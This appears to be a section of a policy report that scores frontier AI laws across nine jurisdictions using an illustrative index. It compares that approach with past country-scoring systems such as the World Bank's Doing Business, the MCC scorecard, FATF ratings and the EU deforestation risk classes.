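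Zeng Yi and Lu Enmeng, who also worked on the AGILE Index, took a different approach in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The report answers 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, then places each country in a tier from S (the highest) to D on 22 indicators. It sets particular conditions for reaching each tier instead of adding up the answers, so strength in one area cannot make up for a missing requirement.

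For the indicator on laws, Tier S requires a cross-sector AI law, binding duties for general-purpose or generative models, rules on synthetic content, a national strategy, ethical standards and at least one penalty or prohibition against a specific AI product. Tier A requires one binding rule or bill and one investigation, regulatory meeting or decision about a product. A country with one rule on deepfakes and one investigation of a chatbot would therefore be in Tier A, while a country with a strict frontier law that its regulators have never used would be in Tier B. Enforcement raises a country's tier, but an investigation by a data protection authority counts even if it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

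The paper gives no totals or rankings for countries and warns readers not to treat the results as a judgement of any country's capacity. A club could still use the underlying questions, several of which it would ask anyway: whether the law requires an assessment before deployment, whether developers must report incidents and near misses, and whether a regulator has ever suspended a system.

### What the frontier laws require

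The table below compares six provisions in nine jurisdictions. Because the EU's maximum fine depends on turnover, the fines shown are for a developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion a year.

| Jurisdiction | Models covered | Deadline to report an incident | Maximum fine | Independent audit | Assessment before release | Power to halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | "without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code of practice | 3% of turnover, or $600 million | outside evaluators, with exceptions, under the code | the Act requires testing | the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
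| California | above 10<sup>26</sup> | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | none | under the developer's own framework | none |
| New York | above 10<sup>26</sup> | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | none | under the developer's own framework | none |
| Illinois | as California | as California | as California | the law requires one | as California | as California |
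| South Korea | above 10<sup>26</sup>, with further criteria | none | 30 million won, about $20,000 | none | the Act requires a risk assessment | the minister can order a violation to stop |
| China | public generative AI services of any size | none specific to AI | none specific to AI | none | security assessment and filing before launch | regulators can suspend a service |
| Japan | no binding duties; ministries issue guidance and can publicise non-compliance | none | none | none | none | none |
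| United Kingdom | no binding duties; developers give the AI Security Institute access voluntarily | none | none | none | none | none |
| US federal | no binding duties; developers make voluntary commitments | none | none | none | none | none |

In the Illinois row, everything except the audit is assumed to match California's terms, because the GW Regulatory Studies Center found that the two laws share their scope and core obligations. The table leaves out general cybersecurity and data protection law, following the World Internet Conference's rule. Several entries simplify long provisions, so a club would need lawyers in each jurisdiction to confirm them.

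The EU's entries differ in legal weight. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but the precise deadlines and the expectation of outside evaluation come from a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, and according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*, its detailed terms bind only the developers that sign.

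### An illustrative trial

The trial below applies the OECD's method to the nine jurisdictions, scoring each provision from 0 to 6 and averaging the scores. The results illustrate the method and are not suitable for use as ratings. Another person could reasonably choose different scales.

| Provision | Scale used in the trial |
|---|---|
| Models covered | 6 for 10<sup>24</sup> operations or for services of any size; one point less for each tenfold rise in the threshold |
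| Incident deadline | 6 for one day, 5 for up to three, 4 for up to seven, 3 for up to 15, 2 for up to 30, 1 for a duty without a number |
| Maximum fine | 6 from $100 million; one point less for each tenfold fall |
| Independent audit | 6 if a statute requires it; 3 if a code expects outside evaluators |
| Assessment before release | 6 for filing with the state; 4 for testing under a statute; 3 for a risk assessment under a statute; 2 for an assessment under the developer's own plan |
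| Power to halt a model | 6 if a regulator can take a model or service off the market; 3 if it can order a violation to stop |

The scales for computation and fines go up in factors of ten because the real values range widely. The other scales involve more judgement. For example, filing with the state scores higher than testing under a statute, on the view that a developer who must file before launch has less freedom than one who tests and then releases. For deadlines, each jurisdiction is scored on its longest ordinary limit, which is 15 days for both California and the EU (under the code).

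| Jurisdiction | Models | Deadline | Fine | Audit | Assessment | Halt | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4.50 | 3 |
| Illinois | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3.17 | 0 |
| China | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3.00 | 0 |
| New York | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.50 | 0 |
| California | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.17 | 0 |
| South Korea | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.00 | 0 |
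| Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US federal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The EU has the highest average score by a wide margin, and the three jurisdictions without binding duties have the lowest. The United Kingdom scores zero here but ranks third in the Government AI Readiness Index.

The minimum score across the six provisions distinguishes the EU but is the same for every other jurisdiction. Illinois, which mandates an audit, scores the same as the United Kingdom, which has no frontier law. A minimum is attractive to a club because it stops a high fine from making up for a missing audit, but the laws are so incomplete that nearly every jurisdiction lacks at least one of the six provisions.

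### Which orderings survive

If one jurisdiction scores at least as high as another on every provision and higher on at least one, it cannot rank below the other, whatever weights a club chooses.

Each of the six jurisdictions with binding duties is stricter in this sense than Japan, the United Kingdom and the US federal level. Only four of the 15 pairs among these six have a clear order. The EU is stricter than California and South Korea, and Illinois and New York are each stricter than California. The Illinois result follows from the assumption that its law is California's plus an audit. In the other 11 pairs, each jurisdiction is stricter in some respect, so the order depends on which respects matter more.

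For example, Illinois leads China by 3.17 to 3.00, but without the audit column Illinois would average 2.6 and China 3.6. Illinois would also fall behind if it lost two points on the terms that the trial borrowed from California. Both rank above New York, but a club that cared mainly about fast incident reports would put New York first.

The EU's first place is more secure. With the other provisions weighted equally, Illinois would overtake it only if the audit carried more than 42% of the total weight. But the EU's lead also depends on counting the code of practice. On the Act alone, the EU would get 1 for deadlines and 0 for audits, which would lower its average to 3.67 and its minimum to 0, like everyone else's. It would also no longer beat California on every provision. If the trial also counted fines under China's general cybersecurity and data laws and gave them a 4, China would average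 3.67 too and tie for first place. Both changes to the coding rules are defensible.

### Too few laws to set a scale

The trial used judgement about factors of ten where the OECD would have calculated percentiles. The fines illustrate why, since only five jurisdictions in the table have one, and the amounts range from about $20,000 in South Korea to $1 million in California and Illinois, $3 million in New York and $600 million in the EU.

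The OECD's ordinary rule uses the 10th and 90th percentiles, which here are about $0.4 million and $361 million. The bottom band would cover fines up to about $73 million, so South Korea and New York would get the same score, although New York's fine is 150 times larger. Because the EU's fine is extreme, the OECD would switch to the 25th and 75th percentiles, $1 million and $3 million, and New York's score would rise from 1 to 5.

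If a sixth government adopted a maximum fine of $5 million, the 75th percentile would rise to $4.5 million and New York's score would fall from 5 to 3, although New York had changed nothing. In the OECD's much larger sample, one new entry hardly moves the cut-offs.

### Duties that developers write themselves

Much of California's law requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so its requirements can vary by developer, unlike an exhaust limit that is the same for every power station it covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the fines of up to $1 million apply when a developer violates its own framework, and that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

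The trial gives the statute one score, even though the statute holds developers to their own promises and may constrain some more than others. One developer might promise to commission outside tests and stop training if a model passes a stated danger level, while another promises to take "appropriate measures". The statute constrains the first developer much more, because a court could tell whether it had kept its promise. A developer can therefore make the law less strict for itself by promising less.

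The EU leaves developers less freedom than California does, because those that sign its code must send the AI Office frameworks that meet set criteria for risk management. The trial reflects this difference by giving the EU 4 for assessments and California 2. But a score based on the statute alone can't capture the difference between the two Californian developers. To capture that, a club would also have to read the developers' frameworks, and would then be rating companies as well as countries.

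### No unit for the risk

The EPS index scores limits on sulphur and nitrogen oxides, which instruments can measure. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major AI law defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or sets out a technical way to verify it. The trial's scale for computation is the nearest equivalent, but computation is an input to training. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is more like a rule that covers power stations above a certain size than a limit on their emissions. A smaller model could be more dangerous than a larger one if its developer trained it on better data.

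The same type of duty can address different dangers. China earns the top score for requiring an assessment and filing before launch. Prabhakar and colleagues describe China's generative AI rules as covering training data, security assessment, user protection and content. The EU's rules for the largest models address systemic risks, and the code's list of these includes loss of control and help with making biological or chemical weapons. A club formed to prevent a catastrophe would care much more about tests for weapons risks than about political content. The trial scores the Chinese and EU assessments on one scale because both are legally required before release.

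Test results would be a better measure of risk than computation, but they are not yet comparable either. The World Internet Conference points out that testers can reach different conclusions about the same model depending on which benchmarks, risk categories and attempts to break its safeguards they use. Until testers agree on methods, a law that requires "evaluation" could mean a week of expert attacks on a model or an afternoon of automated questions.

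### State laws and federal power

The United States has no single score in the trial. It would get 0 if the club counted only federal law and 3.17 if the club used the strictest state's law. A developer that had to comply with all three state laws would face the shortest deadline, the highest fine and the audit, which together would average 3.50. Prabhakar and colleagues leave state law out unless the evaluator declares a wider scope, while the World Internet Conference counts it and records where it applies. Either rule is reasonable, but counting state law would move the United States from last place to second.

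The federal score of zero is also misleading because it leaves out powers the government holds outside AI safety statutes. In June 2026 the Trump administration used one such power to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models, and none of the state laws in the table gives a regulator a similar power. Developers may worry more about these other powers than about the statutes.

### Enforcement so far

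The enforcement record is too short to test any of these scores. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases. South Korea's followed three weeks later, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. New York's duties begin in January 2027. As of October 2026, California has been able to fine frontier developers for nine months, and the Commission for two.

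There is some evidence about capacity. The World Internet Conference looked for both rules and records of what governments had done between January 2024 and August 2026. Only five of the 24 countries it covered had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how developers deploy AI systems, an indicator that includes actual suspensions. Six had them for reporting incidents and near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found that governments had given almost none of the public bodies that evaluate AI models the power to act on the results.

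*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the EU's powers to correct violations depend on enforcement capacity that most member states do not yet have. This matters more for the AI Act's rules on uses such as hiring and policing than for its rules on frontier models, which the Commission supervises itself. Still, the EU's score of 6 for the power to halt a model is based on an article that the Commission has been able to back with fines only since August.

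### The case for coding the law anyway

There are too few frontier laws for percentiles to work, but few enough for people to read them all. Kruse and colleagues had to collect about 16,000 values for the EPS index. The trial needed 54 entries, and adding places where developers might move, such as Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, would bring the total to 72. A few lawyers could read every relevant statute in full and ask each regulator to correct mistakes, so there is no need to score 196 countries with a language model if only a dozen matter.

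Coding the text also captures differences that the general indices barely reflect. In the trial, adding a mandatory audit to California's law raises the average score by one point out of six, whereas GIRAI does not count the state's law at all. This sensitivity could matter because work on the OECD's larger climate database found that strictness was a better guide to emissions than the number of policies.

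The scores are also easier to challenge. A government that objects to a 0 for incident reporting can send the club the article of law that requires such reporting, whereas one that objects to a low GIRAI score has to argue about the weight of low-carbon electricity or the number of workshops. This improves on admitting "trusted partners" by diplomatic judgement, because outsiders can see and check the reason for each decision.

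Dated portfolios could help even if the ranking remained disputed. Like the EPS index, the scores may be better for tracking one country over time than for comparing countries. Without settling whether China or Illinois is stricter, a club could notice that a member had repealed its reporting duty or raised its threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

A club could publish a tier for each of the six provisions without combining them into a total, as the World Internet Conference did with its 22 indicators. It could also list the inspections, orders and fines under each law, though there have been few so far.

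## What happened when country scores carried consequences

Coding the text of frontier laws makes a score more accurate, but it does not show how governments would behave once the score had consequences. Some evidence comes from other fields, where country scores have had them. The World Bank ranked countries on how easy it was to run a business, and governments treated the ranking as a signal to investors. A US aid agency uses scores to choose which poorer countries may receive large grants. An international body rates countries on how well they fight money laundering, and banks act on its ratings. The European Union has sorted countries into risk classes that affect how closely it checks imports linked to deforestation.

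Governments responded to these scoring systems in four ways. Some made real reforms that changed how officials and firms behaved. Some made paper reforms that changed only the laws or procedures that earned points. Some pressed the scorer for a better result, and others publicly attacked the method. One government could do several of these at once. Paper reform can look like real reform from the outside for years.

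### What Doing Business scored

The World Bank issued 17 annual editions of Doing Business, the last covering 190 economies. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, an assessment by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group, describes the method. Lawyers, accountants and other experts in each country estimated what the rules required of a standard firm in the largest city, or in the two largest if the country had more than 100 million people. For construction permits, every expert considered the same hypothetical warehouse. The Bank then combined ten sets of indicators into one score and ranked countries by it.

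Time, cost, and the number of procedures and documents made up 62.5% of the score. Another 25.6% depended on whether a country had particular laws or institutions, and only 11.9% on results observed in practice. Most of the score was therefore based on quantities with units, such as days, as the OECD's environmental index is. But a country rose in the ranking by requiring less of firms, whereas an AI club would want to reward stricter rules for developers.

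A country's rank had no formal consequences, but many leaders cared about it. In 2012 Russia's president ordered his government to raise the country from 120th place to 20th by 2018. Indonesia's president wanted his country to reach 40th. The evaluators estimate that the indicators informed 676 World Bank projects, worth $15.5 billion, between the 2010 and 2020 financial years. The United States also used some of the indicators to help decide which countries received its aid.

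### Reforms aimed at the ranking

*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) presents the best evidence that the ranking changed policy. More than 50 countries had set up reform committees that used the Bank's indicators. Between 2007 and 2014, those countries averaged 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while countries without committees averaged 1.2 reforms a year and fell 13 places.

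The committees also seem to have chosen their reforms well. Each reform moved a country up about 1.03 places if it had a committee and 0.55 places if it did not. Doshi and colleagues conclude that governments picked reforms strategically to improve their rank. But their list shows only which committees existed in 2015, not when they were founded, so some governments may have improved first and set up a committee afterwards.

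To separate the effect of ranking from the general move toward deregulation, Doshi and colleagues tested for a change in 2006, when the World Bank first published a full ranking. They used four measures of how hard it is to start a business, and controlled for national income, growth, type of political system and Bank loans. All four measures improved faster after 2006. When the researchers also allowed for a steady trend over time, the improvement remained for only two measures, with weak statistical significance.

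| Measure | Change after 2006 | Change after 2006, allowing for a trend |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of starting a business | about −11% | about −5% (weakly significant) |
| Number of procedures | about −3.5% | about −2% (weakly significant) |
| Days needed | about −8% | about −3% (not significant) |
| Minimum capital | about −10% (weakly significant) | none |

These effects are modest, as Doshi and colleagues acknowledge. The test was also hard, because governments had time to react before the official ranking began. The Bank had been publishing the underlying data since 2002 and had released a list of the best and worst performers in 2005.

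An experiment suggests one reason governments cared about their rank. Doshi and colleagues recruited 150 investment professionals in the United States and described an unnamed emerging economy to them, using India's figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. Some participants were also told that it ranked 30th in Doing Business, some that it ranked 130th, and the rest saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, participants who saw 30th were 1.1 points more willing to recommend an investment than those who saw 130th. Those who saw no rank were about 1 point more willing than those who saw 130th, and did not differ significantly from those who saw 30th.

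In this experiment, a bad rank did harm and a good one brought little benefit. If investors behave the same way outside a survey, governments near the bottom have more to gain from a better score than those already in the middle. But participants risked no money and had only a few facts to go on, so the rank probably influenced them more than it would in a real decision.

The Independent Evaluation Group agrees that the indicators were powerful motivators. Doing Business recorded 2,960 positive national reforms in 184 economies over its last 11 editions. Some governments went further than the index required. Morocco created a committee in 2010 to work on the indicators, and it later took up issues outside them and extended its work to the regions. Afghanistan's agenda, by contrast, stayed limited to what the index covered.

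The evaluators found it much harder to show that the reforms helped the economy. In their own statistical analysis, they found few systematic links between changes in a country's indicators and its growth, employment, foreign investment, trade or productivity. They also read ten of the memos in which Bank staff told governments how to improve. The memos contained useful advice but rarely drew on anything except Doing Business, so they risked missing a country's larger problems.

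African Business' *World Bank's Doing Business index did not boost growth, says new study* (2023) reports similar doubts from researchers, who suspect that governments concentrated on items the Bank measured even where these mattered little. They note that Rwanda ranked 38th in the 2020 edition, ahead of the Netherlands at 42nd, and suggest that gaming may be the reason. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because Rwanda made many genuine changes and four places is a small gap. Asking firms what happened to them is a stronger test.

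### Official days and reported days

The World Bank also ran Enterprise Surveys, in which managers reported how long they had waited for permits and imports. *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) compared these answers with the official times for more than 100 countries. The median official time for a construction permit was 210 days, while the average time firms reported was 59 days.

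Firms in the same country also reported very different experiences. In Ecuador, the official time to start a business was 65 days. Among 265 firms there that had obtained an operating licence, the fastest tenth had waited a day or less and the slowest tenth had waited 60 days or more, so no single figure could describe both groups.

The differences between countries were hardly more informative. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett estimated how firms' waiting times changed as the official time for a construction permit rose from 77 days to 601. Firms at the 25th percentile, which they call "favored", found a way round the strict rules, and their wait rose by only 2.7 days. For firms at the 90th percentile, the wait rose by 130 days, and all of that increase came at the lower end of the official range.

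Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett compared the official times for legal procedures with the times firms reported. In countries surveyed more than once, a cut in the official time was as likely to go with a rise in the reported time as with a fall. A government could climb the ranking by shortening a legal procedure while firms waited longer. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), the published version of the comparison, concludes that the official times do not summarise firms' experience "even modestly well". It argues that where strict rules are weakly enforced, they create room for "deals" between firms and officials.

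Reported times may be shorter on average than official times partly because the surveys count only firms that obtained a permit, and because many of those firms' buildings were probably simpler than the Bank's standard warehouse. These differences do not explain why official and reported times so often moved in opposite directions.

Kar, Pritchett and colleagues (2019), in *Doing business in a deals world*, studied how the gap between official rules and the waits firms report depends on the strength of the state. They measured the share of firms in each country that reported a "quick deal", a wait of less than 15 days. Official rules were weakly related to reported waits everywhere, and even more weakly in states with little capacity to carry out policy. In the weakest states with strict rules, the relationship reversed, and stricter rules went with more quick deals. The official requirements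 had become so burdensome that firms had a reason to pay to avoid them and officials had a reason to let them.

Practical measures can also mislead. Kar and colleagues found that most firms reported quick deals both in Malaysia, which has a capable government, and in Sudan, which they class as a failing state. A short wait may mean an efficient office or an official who takes bribes. The Independent Evaluation Group describes a country that thoroughly streamlined its construction permits but where businesses said that approval still required meeting an official who expected a bribe.

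The gap between rules on paper and in practice may be smaller for frontier AI than for builders in poor countries, because the rules would apply to a few very large companies, mostly under capable governments. The gap could still be large in a state that adopted a strict law to join a club and had no staff to enforce it.

### Changes of method and changes of rank

India rose from 130th to 100th in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking in a single year, and the Bank credited sustained reform. Kar and colleagues cite a recalculation by Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa, who applied one method to all years and found a much smaller rise. The Bank had also changed its method, and the published ranks did not separate the effect of that change from the effect of India's reforms.

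Chile's rank, by contrast, fell under its socialist president, Michelle Bachelet, after the Bank added new components, such as the time firms spend dealing with taxes. Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, publicly criticised the method in January 2018, and the Bank commissioned an outside audit. Whatever the Bank's motive, its change of method had lowered Chile's international standing, and other governments could see that the method was worth disputing.

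### China, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Azerbaijan

The best-documented case of pressure on a scorer comes from inside the World Bank, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how staff had come to alter data in the 2018 and 2020 editions of *Doing Business*. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) drew on 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

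China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials told the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and other senior staff that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. The Bank was then negotiating a capital increase with its member states, in which China was expected to play an important part. In October 2017 the Doing Business team finished its next report, which ranked China 85th. China's score had improved, but the scores of countries ranked near it had improved more.

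According to Machen and colleagues, the president's aides then asked the team to simulate adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have raised China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected that for political reasons and asked for alternatives. The team considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same change would have helped other large countries. A small group then looked for individual entries they could defend changing without affecting other countries. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point out of 100, and its rank returned to 78th.

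A change of less than one point in the score was therefore worth seven places in the ranking. Scores in the middle of a ranking are so close together that an adjustment a reviewer would accept as a matter of opinion can offset a year of other countries' reforms. The legal rights entry was convenient to change because experts had disagreed about what the Chinese law did.

Machen and colleagues write that their review does not imply improper conduct by Chinese officials, who had a legitimate interest in their ranking. They found no proof that Kim ordered the changes, but they conclude that Georgieva applied pressure. In a statement quoted by niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, she said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role.

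Two years later the issue was a list of the most improved countries. A draft put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Machen and colleagues report that Simeon Djankov, one of the index's founders and by then a director at the Bank, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. An employee checked Jordan's data and found them correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. One change was to the time needed to comply with value added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team changed its data too, although its overall rank stayed the same.

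Saudi Arabia had bought substantial advisory services from the Bank, some on subjects that Doing Business measured. Djankov had also predicted in a speech there that the country's results would improve. Machen and colleagues think a senior staff member probably wanted to reward the country for its role in the Bank, including those contracts. Djankov attributed the change to two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied suggesting that Jordan should lose its place.

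Djankov suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the local experts who supplied the data. The team audited the entries and confirmed most of them, but according to Machen and colleagues, it left out three reforms on his instructions. Azerbaijan lost nearly two points and dropped off the list of top improvers. Djankov also brought forward a change in how the index scored the protection of minority investors after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score, and many other countries lost points as a result. He said the changes made the report more accurate.

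Djankov may have been right about Azerbaijan, since Machen and colleagues at WilmerHale did not examine whether the data were true. But a scorer who suspects that a government has coached the experts has no good option if the rules do not cover the case. Machen and colleagues found few written procedures. Djankov justified leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms by citing the "Uzbekistan Protocol", an unwritten rule for holding back suspicious reforms, but others on the team said they knew of no such established rule. Many employees on short contracts feared for their jobs, and some needed those contracts to stay in the United States legally.

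The Bank's position made this worse because it scored countries while also lending to them, selling them advice on improving, and relying on them for capital. Most employees the investigators interviewed raised the conflict of interest over advisory work. The Independent Evaluation Group found that client governments did not see a problem, though it noted that interviewing them online may have affected their candor. Several clients had approached the Bank because they thought it knew how to raise their scores.

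### The end of the ranking and its successor

Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, and the Bank paused the next edition. On 16 September 2021, the Bank released the investigation and announced that it would discontinue the report (World Bank 2021). The investigators had recommended less drastic measures, including written methods, outside audits, a tighter embargo on draft rankings and open access to the underlying data. All of these would suit an index of AI rules.

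According to the Independent Evaluation Group, the Bank presented a first outline of a successor in February 2022. The first edition of that successor, Business Ready (B-READY), came out in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. B-READY scores each topic on three pillars: the regulations on paper, the public services that help firms comply, and how efficiently things work in practice, which draws on surveys of firms. The Bank publishes the three results separately and no longer ranks countries by a single overall score.

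This design answers Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett's main criticism, since a gap between law and practice now shows up in the results. In the first edition, economies averaged about 65 out of 100 for regulation and about 50 for public services. Without a single rank, governments also have less reason to fight over any one entry. But the results no longer give a simple answer, so a club that wanted one would have to decide how much good law could make up for poor practice.

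### The Millennium Challenge Corporation's scorecard

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) is a US government agency that has offered large grants, known as compacts, to low-income and lower-middle-income countries since 2004. Its use of scores is closer to a club's entry test than Doing Business is, because the scores help decide whether a country can receive a grant. The agency takes its scores from outside bodies such as Freedom House and the World Bank, using 20 indicators that cover political rights, corruption, health, education and economic policy.

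A country passes most indicators by scoring above the median of countries with similar incomes. Under the rules the agency has used for most of the past decade, a country must pass at least 10 of the 20. It must also pass the corruption indicator and either political rights or civil liberties, and good results elsewhere cannot offset a failure on these requirements. The agency's board can still decline a country that passes, or take account of trends when a country narrowly fails.

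Hard hurdles stop a corrupt government from qualifying on other indicators, such as vaccination rates, but they make errors in a single indicator more important. The corruption scores run from roughly −2.5 to 2.5, and the World Bank publishes a margin of error with each one. If a country is truly 0.1 above the median and its score has a standard error of 0.15, the score has about a 25% chance of falling below the median. If the errors were independent from year to year, the country would have a 77% chance of failing at least once in five years without becoming any more corrupt. Real errors persist because the same sources are used for the score each year, so the country is more likely to pass repeatedly or fail repeatedly than it would be with independent errors.

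Evidence suggests that governments tried to qualify. In a 2006 study, Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc found that potential recipients improved on 25% more indicators after the agency's creation than before it. Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher later found a strong early effect on corruption. The effect weakened as governments became less sure how much aid they would get and when. Higher scores do not prove that people noticed a difference, for the reasons seen in the Enterprise Surveys. But several indicators measure results such as immunisation, which are harder to improve by decree than a registration procedure.

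Relying on outside scorers protects the agency from some pressure, since it can't change a score itself, but also exposes it to the scorers' mistakes and decisions. Doshi and colleagues note that the agency used parts of Doing Business to award funding, so when the Bank ended the report, an American aid programme lost a source it depended on. A club that used GIRAI or another published index would run the same risk.

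In April 2025 the Trump administration moved to shut down most of the MCC's work, though it later let some compacts continue, including Nepal's. A country that had spent years improving its scores could still lose its grant because of an election in the United States.

### Two ratings at the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF and its regional partners send assessors to each country. The assessors rate the country's technical compliance with 40 recommendations on laws and powers, and its effectiveness on 11 outcomes, such as whether it investigates and prosecutes money laundering. Trager and colleagues took the outcome ratings as a model for AI.

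In a review that FATF published in April 2022, 76% of assessed countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% had only low or moderate ratings for how effectively banks and other private firms prevented money laundering. A decade of pressure had changed laws far more than firms' practices. The effectiveness ratings are more subjective than the ratings of laws, since assessors must judge whether the number of prosecutions or seizures fits the risks a country faces.

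In the evaluation round that began in 2013, any one of several conditions could send a country to a closer review by FATF, which does not average the ratings. One was 20 or more poor ratings among the 40 recommendations. Another was low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including two rated low. A country with excellent laws could therefore come under review for not applying them.

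Countries that fail to fix the problems go on a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, known as the grey list. FATF does not ask members to impose sanctions on them, but banks may check their customers more closely or avoid them. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country is added to the list. The estimate cannot fully separate the effect of listing from the effect of the problems that led to it, but governments clearly want to get off the list. Pakistan, which was listed from 2018 to 2022, completed two action plans with 34 items in total. FATF sent a team to check the work on site before removing Pakistan from the list.

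The on-site check makes it harder for countries to reform only on paper. Politics can still affect listings, because FATF's members decide on them together and some members are rivals. India's foreign minister said in 2021 that his government had helped to keep Pakistan on the list. Poorer states also complained that the burden of the system fell mainly on them. In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on countries with larger financial sectors, and said it would not normally give priority to the least developed countries.

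An AI club could copy FATF's practice of judging laws separately from their effectiveness more easily than it could assess effectiveness. FATF's assessors can examine court cases, seized assets and thousands of reports from banks. A frontier AI regulator might supervise three companies and have opened no cases, which could mean that the companies comply or that the regulator has not looked.

### The EU's deforestation risk classes

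The EU's 2023 deforestation regulation contains the closest precedent for a country rating that changes the terms of trade. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, and many products made from them. Companies that place these goods on the EU market must show that producers obeyed local law and did not use land deforested after 2020. The European Commission rates each country, or part of a country, as low, standard or high risk.

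| Risk class | Share of companies that authorities must check each year | Duties on importers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | simplified; no full risk assessment unless there are signs of a problem |
| Standard | 3% | full |
| High | 9%, and 9% of the goods | full |

The regulation requires the Commission to consider mainly the rate of deforestation and forest degradation, the expansion of farmland for the seven commodities, and trends in their production. The Commission may also consider a country's laws, their enforcement, and any agreement the country has with the EU. The main criteria thus describe what happens to forests rather than policy, and an AI club has no similar measure of harm.

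The Commission's first list, published in May 2025, put 140 countries in the low-risk class, including every EU member, the United States and China. The high-risk class, which the Commission had reserved for countries already under relevant international or EU sanctions, contained only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which have lost large areas of forest, were among the roughly 50 countries in the standard-risk class.

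Malaysia's government objected that its standard-risk rating was unfair and the data were out of date. Environmental groups objected that the high-risk class left out the countries where most deforestation happens. In July 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the Commission to withdraw the list. Many members wanted a negligible-risk class added, which would have eased the duties on farmers and foresters in their own constituencies.

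It is too early to say whether the classes have changed anything in forests, because companies do not yet have to comply. The EU postponed the start by a year from December 2024, then in December 2025 postponed it again, to 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and 30 June 2027 for the smallest. Legislators also asked the Commission to review and simplify the law. Trading partners and European industries had pressed for delay, and they gained more from it than any country gained from changing its class.

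Misclassifying a country does less damage than a mistake about club membership, because the rating changes how much checking the country's goods receive. Goods from a high-risk country can still enter the EU if the importer shows where they came from and that the land was not deforested. Goods from a low-risk country must meet the same basic standard.

### Which designs went with which responses

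The four systems differ in who scored, what counted and what followed, and the responses differ with them.

| System | Who scored | What counted most | What was at stake | Main responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Business | staff of the World Bank | legal time and cost, in one rank | reputation, investment | many reforms, often on paper; pressure on the scorer |
| MCC scorecard | outside bodies | 20 passes or fails, with hard hurdles | large grants | some improvement in indicators |
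| FATF | teams of assessors | laws and effectiveness, rated separately | access to banks and capital | new laws, slower change in practice; lobbying among members |
| EU deforestation classes | European Commission | mainly forest loss and farm expansion | level of checks on imports | attacks on the method; pressure for delay |

Governments could most easily reform on paper where the text of a rule earned most of the points. Doing Business gave them a list of procedures to shorten and rewarded them immediately for doing so. FATF's separate effectiveness ratings made paper reform visible but did not prevent it. GIRAI would be vulnerable to paper reform, since one non-binding strategy covering every topic could lift a country above the world average.

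Scorers came under pressure when they had discretion over the scores and depended on the governments they scored. World Bank staff could change an entry late, with few written rules, while their managers needed those governments' favour. A club that scored its own members would face similar incentives, because a government on the borderline might also be an ally or a large market. In the American case, using outside scorers removed one route for pressure, though governments may still have lobbied the bodies that supplied the indicators.

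Governments and companies attacked the method most loudly where one authority announced country classes that directly affected trade, because they could see exactly what a class would cost them and could complain to a legislature. Real reform is the hardest response to link to any scoring design, because only surveys of firms or visits by assessors could detect it. The clearest gains came on matters that a government controlled and could change quickly.

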